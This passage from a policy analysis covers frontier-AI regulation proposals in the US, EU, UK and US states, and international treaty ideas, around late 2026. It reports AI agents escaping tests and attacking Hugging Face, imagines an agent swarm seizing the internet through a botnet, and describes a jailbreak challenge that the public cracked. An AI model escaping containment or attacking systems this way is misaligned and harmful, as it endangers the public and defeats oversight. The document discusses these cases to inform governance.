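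The FRONTIER Act may also miss some dangerous developers. A company enters each higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework, audit or outside evaluator. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though training keeps getting more efficient. These rules spare start-ups, which is one of the sponsors' aims. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, praising the bill for covering only a "handful of companies". A power to bring in particular smaller developers, like the European Commission's power to designate models, would narrow this gap and still protect most start-ups.

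The standard is difficult to apply. An evaluator must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. If a model could speed up drug research but has a small chance of helping someone cause an epidemic, two careful evaluators could use the same tests and still disagree, because no one has a reliable figure for either the benefit or the chance of an epidemic. The law would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, but it leaves loss of their licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

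Another risk of giving the emergency power to the commerce secretary is that the secretary is a political appointee who also promotes American business and would appoint the under secretary. The FRONTIER Act would prevent a repeat of the worst feature of the Fable 5 affair, because the rest of the government, including the president, could not restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. But this limit applies only if officials give that risk as a substantial reason, so an official who relied on a different ground might still use export controls.

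After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, wanted to add rules about containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The July text would require the largest developers to let evaluators examine the risks from models used internally, but would not require them to isolate an agent in any particular way.

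The obvious objection to Anthropic's bill is that a regulated company wrote it. The bill would limit the government's ability to do to Anthropic what it did in June. The standard for stopping a model is also very high, requiring a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Baker Botts points out that leading AI companies had recently disclosed incidents, none of which caused harm on that scale. This suggests that the government would seldom use the power, though it could still be useful because a judge would consider what might happen next. The FRONTIER Act has similar thresholds, so Anthropic's bill differs from it mainly in who decides.

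Critics of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act warn that slowing American development could make the country less competitive, The Standard reports. The pause it would impose on American developers could not stop foreign ones, and Congress could extend it for years by refusing to fund the department. The threshold is low enough to cover GPT-4, a model from 2023. Developers could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, which, read literally, could stop them from fixing a safety fault. Crowell & Moring list the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria for superintelligence, and a good coding assistant can arguably do that already. The case for the bill is strongest if the danger is so great that no evaluator could be trusted to catch it in time. If so, it would be reasonable to accept these drawbacks, but much harder to explain why a national law would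 be enough.

### The European regulator at work

The European Commission's AI Office has many of the powers that American legislators were still debating. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Most developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

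The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, about four times Rasser's figure for CAISI. Only some of them work on frontier models, because the office also supports European AI research and helps apply other parts of the Act. As part of the Commission, the office has experienced lawyers and a connection to other branches of European regulation. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it may hesitate to punish an American company during a tariff dispute. An independent agency could more easily ignore such pressure.

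Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's requirements, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but the Commission has said they may get more requests for information because the office will know less about what they are doing. The office began enforcement with requests for information, and by December 2026 it had announced no fines.

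Four months without a fine is not good evidence that the office is weak. The Commission opened cases against Apple and Meta under its law on large digital platforms in March 2024 and fined them about 13 months later, in April 2025. A better early test is whether companies answer the office's questions fully and whether the office checks the answers.

If the model in the example were due for release in Europe, the Commission could probably use interim measures to keep it off the market, since releasing a model with a serious known risk and no adequate safeguards would look like a breach of the Act. But it might again not find out in time. Companies that signed the code promise to give the office a safety report by the time they release a model, so the office might not learn of the danger until 8 March, though it could ask sooner if it had reason for concern.

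The European system does not require developers to get permission before releasing general-purpose models, though American politicians often describe it as prior approval, as Senator Cruz did in 2025. A fairer objection is that the Commission's powers are so new that nobody can yet say how it will use them. An uncertain investigation may worry a company more than a licence with clear conditions.

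### A single regulator for Britain

Britain had no comparable law at the start of autumn 2026. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The committee was concerned with severe risks to human rights. A regulator focused on those risks would need to consider how people use AI, for example to decide who gets a job or a welfare payment, as well as how companies build the most capable models. The regulator would give someone harmed by an AI system one place to complain, even if the harm crossed the boundaries between existing regulators. It would also help when nobody knows whether the developer or the organisation using the system is at fault.

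The disadvantage is that these jobs are very different. Investigating a biased recruitment tool requires knowledge of employment law, while checking whether a frontier model can design a pathogen requires biologists and secure computers. A single regulator could hire both kinds of specialist, but urgent complaints from the public might leave it little time for rare catastrophic risks. The separate frontier regulator that Ritchie and colleagues proposed in 2025 would avoid this problem, though it would do less for people harmed by ordinary uses of AI. Parliament could instead create one regulator with a protected budget for frontier models, so that neither job crowded out the other.

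### State laws and the preemption dispute

American states moved faster than Congress. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The law goes beyond requiring a company to publish a safety plan, because an outsider must examine what the company does. But a state has less influence than Congress over a developer with no offices or computers there, and the quality of the audits will depend on having enough competent auditors.

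New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which will not license models. A financial regulator is an unusual place for an AI office, but the department has experience supervising powerful companies and can charge them fees.

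Two California bills from 2025 dealt with private oversight. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, much like the bargain that Scherer and Ball proposed. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits and would let the public report misconduct. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to trace but would not by itself show that an auditor was competent.

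Congress could override much of this work. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the Illinois and New York laws and California's SB 53 as targets of the bill's preemption clause. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those against fraud. State attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

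The earlier draft was broader. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). These included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that they feared technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws.

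One of the signers was Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. Earlier in the year he had proposed a state law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called it "unfixable", and it did not pass the state senate. At a debate in December, he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep control of issues like deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online.

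At the same debate, Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, argued for one consistent national standard. He said conflicting rules could be especially expensive for small companies, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption of AI that the group assumes would follow, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. It also has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which covers a few large developers and leaves most state rules on the use of AI alone.

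Trahan's revision offers a compromise known as floor preemption, in which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, it would override a state deadline of 15 days but not one of 24 hours. The comparison would be harder if a state allowed 15 days but required reports of many more kinds of incident. A court or the new office would have to decide which law was more protective, and companies would have to follow the stricter state rules in the meantime.

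The Trump administration had tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws were already preempted if they conflicted with federal regulation. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, maintains that the president cannot abolish state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order alone does not displace a valid state law, but the task force can still have considerable effect, because even a weak lawsuit may persuade a state to soften its rules.

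Preparing 50 different audits of the same model would be wasteful for a developer, but a weak federal law that overrode every state law could leave the public less protected than before. A federal minimum, which states could exceed, is the better arrangement until Congress has shown that it can fund a competent regulator and keep its rules up to date. Congress could reduce companies' costs by requiring states to accept a federal audit that covers the same requirements as their own.

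### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring report that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Those voters may have been thinking as much about electricity bills and local building projects as about frontier models. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

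The Democratic majorities are too small to make law without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. With the seats they had won by December, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

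Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, while others prefer audits or rules about particular dangers. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but incoming committee leaders reportedly lobbied against one to protect their authority. Such disputes can delay a bill even when most members support its purpose.

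The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, but it has not passed and will expire when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, may win more Democratic votes while taking away the uniform national rule that Republicans and technology companies wanted in return for regulation. Trump might sign a bill that turned the promises in his accord into law, but he would have less reason to do so if it also protected stricter state rules.

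Narrower measures seem more likely to pass. Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee have already supported a permanent testing centre. Moran, who wrote the Republican incident-reporting bill, also co-chairs a new cross-party AI caucus with more than two dozen members. A law that combined a testing centre with incident reporting would give the government specialists and earlier warning of danger, but no lawful and reviewable way to stop a model. The government might therefore respond to the next emergency with another letter from the commerce secretary.

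## Proposals for a global body at the end of 2026

A regulator in Washington or Brussels could do little about a model trained and used in China, and most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 raised AI. Britain proposed global principles, and Türkiye wanted a UN convention. Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. Singapore also proposed a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements.

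The proposals differ mainly in how much power they would give to anyone outside a national government. The weakest would only have a global body share information or state principles, while the strongest would ban large training runs everywhere. Their value depends on whether the United States and China would join, whether anyone could detect cheating, and who would oversee the body.

### Hotlines and shared principles

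The United States and China have already agreed to limited cooperation on AI. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

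Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking them. A call through the channel could correct that mistake and give them the details they need to block the agents. Neither country gives up much, which is probably why both agreed.

But American officials can pass on only what they know. OpenAI was slow to discover its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and Congress has not yet required developers to report such incidents. National reporting laws would make the channel much more useful. Either government could also keep quiet on purpose, and the other might never find out. No separate body supervises the channel, so each government has to judge the other's honesty for itself.

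Shared principles are also easy to accept but hard to enforce. In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles, according to FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This would give the principles some force, much as the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues relied on access to trade. But someone would still have to examine each company to check that it was following the principles it had signed.

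### Standards written by companies or democracies

Regroup Playbook reports that Bill Gates wanted a new worldwide organisation for AI, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the US government should lead in setting shared standards for frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported a "global standards body". Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

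Amodei's own plan gives an international body little authority. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would use compatible safety standards and share chips with one another while denying them to adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs and would regulate its developers roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft makers, with compulsory testing and the power to block a release. Other countries could join the coalition if they met its standards.

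By September, Amodei also wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two would give researchers time to greatly reduce the danger.

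His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The last step conflicts with another part of the plan. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for excluding China, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Global Times speaks for an interested party, but China would have little reason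 to accept standards written by a coalition trying to hold it back. Washington could offer to relax the export controls in return for inspections. Amodei would keep the controls, so he could offer China only a lower risk of disaster. Hassabis's American-led standards might face similar suspicion.

The embedded evaluators are the plan's best means of detecting cheating. They could watch a company train a model and compare what they saw with what the company had promised, whereas an outside tester might see only the finished product. But they could not detect a project at a company that refused to admit them, or one inside a defence ministry.

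Another question is who would choose the evaluators and write the standards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower pace might suit such a company even if its fears were sincere. Amodei partly answers this by asking governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, but governments would also have to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators.

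### The declaration led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept compulsory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate their standards, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold.

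The word "explore" does not commit anyone to creating the institution, and a body that could only call meetings could not stop a model's release. But governments have not agreed when they must discuss a dangerous model, and nobody decides whether the conditions that the UN's advisers set in 2024 for creating an agency have been met. An institution that monitored thresholds could fill these gaps if governments agreed on the tests beforehand.

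Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the declaration at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres welcomed the declaration the same day. More than 30 countries later backed it, according to Regroup Playbook.

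The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy were absent from the launch. DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports an interview in which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body merely because it belonged to the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and the G20 would also take up the subject because they were more focused. Of the two, only the G20 includes China.

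### The Barbados call

Guterres made a firmer request on 23 November at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked governments to develop an AI risk management framework "within the next year", "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice.

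The list does not specify who would do the evaluating. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres wanted countries to use common terms, make their assessments comparable and share what they learned from serious incidents, but he did not want a single model for every country. So the oversight might come from national institutes that follow the same methods, without a global inspectorate.

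Comparable assessments would help most where governments have few specialists. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A small ministry could rely on a test done in Singapore if it knew what the testers had measured. It would still need some tests of its own, because a model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in a Caribbean creole. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, told the summit that models perform worse and may be less safe in many such languages, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

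The summit was not meant to produce a treaty. In *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, Berliner Zeitung described the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal with no firm promises of money, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. A proposed fund to help countries build expertise was seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration named no donors.

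China might join a framework this flexible. According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), it was among more than 20 countries that had nominated centres for the UN's network on AI expertise by July. This is weak evidence that China would accept independent oversight, because nominating a centre is a much smaller concession than letting outsiders test an unreleased model. The United States seems less likely to join while its own testing centre has instructions to oppose burdensome foreign rules. Without American and Chinese cooperation, evaluators could test the models that companies sold abroad but not the ones they used internally.

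Someone would also have to check the evaluators. Regroup Playbook notes that private auditors want a globally recognised benchmark and that none exists. Testers in two or three countries could repeat each important evaluation and publish any disagreement. The UN's panel could review their methods, though it has no right to see the models.

Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, almost a year after he leaves office. His advisory body estimated in 2023 that common standards alone would take 12 to 24 months, so governments would have to start soon. The General Assembly is due to meet on 15 December 2026, and the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance follows in May 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs are supposed to seek agreement on priorities, which gives them an opportunity to ask who would do the independent oversight.

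### A treaty to cap training

A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone, and it wants a much stronger agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty and explains how it would work. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming much more capable until researchers knew how to control it, which could take decades.

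The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested for everyone outside their consortium. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous.

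Members would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption, informants, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Members would also track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the facilities and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

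The limit of 16 chips fits the training thresholds fairly well. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to complete a run of 10²² operations but nearly five years to complete one of 10²⁴. Finishing the larger run in 100 days would take about 290 chips, which would cost roughly $9 million at the same price, and inspectors could easily overlook a site that small. One such run would probably not be catastrophic at first, since developers had trained far larger models by 2025. The tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier run would be much harder to hide.

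Small sites would become more dangerous as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²² after a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete it in under three weeks. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more capable general models and into anything that would make cheating easier. It would still allow specialised systems, such as those in self-driving cars.

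This is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so members could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. But a researcher can work out a new idea without many chips, so a member that hid such work would be harder to catch than one that hid a large data centre. Governments might also disagree about whether a new idea made general models more capable.

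A council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. The two countries could also verify each other's compliance independently. This is a reasonable protection against a captured or careless inspectorate, because each government has a strong interest in exposing the other's violations. Smaller members would have much less protection if the two agreed to bend the rules in their own favour.

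If a country broke the rules or built a dangerous project outside the treaty, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then try to disrupt the project in other ways. Scher and colleagues cite past interventions against violators of arms control agreements as precedents. Such interventions could themselves be dangerous, especially if the accused country had nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could be such a first step. But the plan becomes harder to carry out over time, as chips spread and governments may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have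 to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

### When a halt should end

Before signing such a treaty, governments would want to know how they could get out of it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once research on controlling AI has succeeded for years, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong protections against misuse. A single, globally monitored development project might also be a condition. These are sensible aims, but governments could argue for years about whether they had achieved them.

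Finke (2026), in the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties reviewed defines the success that would end it. Their terms for ending mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early. Finke therefore compares possible conditions for raising the training limit on four points: whether they reflect the real risk, whether everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

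The conditions for lifting the limits that are easiest to verify tend to be poor measures of risk. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has ended, but companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the last year preparing for an enormous training run. Governments could count AI accidents instead, but someone who wanted to keep the limits might cause accidents deliberately. A period without accidents under the limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

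Even a technical test can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which outsiders spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits even though the safeguards could not withstand wider use.

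Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The proposal draws on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they agreed on binding cuts. Finke would impose the limits first, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

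The two plans would have opposite results if governments disagreed about ending the ban. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, restrictions would normally continue until members accepted that AI was safe, so a country that benefited from the ban could prolong it by rejecting the evidence. Under Finke's, a country that wanted the ban to end could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. If the danger is extinction, keeping a ban too long is a less serious mistake than ending it too soon. But more governments would probably sign for five years than for an unknown number of decades, so Finke's plan has the better chance of getting a treaty started.

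Finke would also let a country leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, for example if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members unable to respond. But the leading powers would already have data centres, so if one of them left, it could begin a prohibited training run as soon as the notice expired.

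Earlier treaties show that such exits are a real possibility. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, but international inspectors still have no access to the country.

### The objection from sovereignty

A government that joined a training treaty would give up part of its control over research, industry and possibly defence. It would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, where they might learn commercial or military secrets. It would also have to watch its own researchers and know who owned large numbers of chips, and it could misuse those powers against critics. Scher and colleagues concede most of this but reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence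 first could gain unrivalled power, and the decision might rest with ten people or fewer. Their reply depends on superintelligence being a real prospect, and someone who doubts that has good reason to reject the surveillance.

Small states complain instead that they already lack control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that countries like hers often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wanted an AI company to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and thought any purchase of a model should include the right to cut it off in an emergency. A global framework could help her get both, since one small buyer has little bargaining power. A council of two great powers might instead leave Barbados permanently without a say.

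Lighter arrangements avoid much of the problem because each country keeps its own regulator. But a treaty can attract many members because the countries it most needs to bind have stayed out. Finke notes that 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none of them has nuclear weapons. An AI institution with a hundred members that did not include the United States or China could do useful work on testing and training, but it could not inspect most frontier developers.

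### The objection from competition

In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Many people who dislike the slogan share the concern that if one country limits its developers, rivals may catch up, gain a military advantage and write the rules themselves. The Brussels Times reports that company heads are also divided, and that those of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Delay could also postpone better medicines and other benefits.

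Scher and colleagues accept that no country can solve this alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. A worldwide limit would remove the reason to race only if each side believed it could catch the other cheating.

A common cap would also benefit China more than the United States. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a cap, American companies could no longer stay ahead by training larger models, while Chinese companies could keep training larger ones until they reached the limit. The United States would therefore probably agree only if it feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead. Amodei, who fears both, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in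 November, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The objection is much weaker against incident reports and common tests. A company might spend a few more weeks on an evaluation, but its rivals would have to do the same, and neither country would have to train smaller models. Common tests could also save money. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report warning that differing national standards are already raising the cost of doing business.
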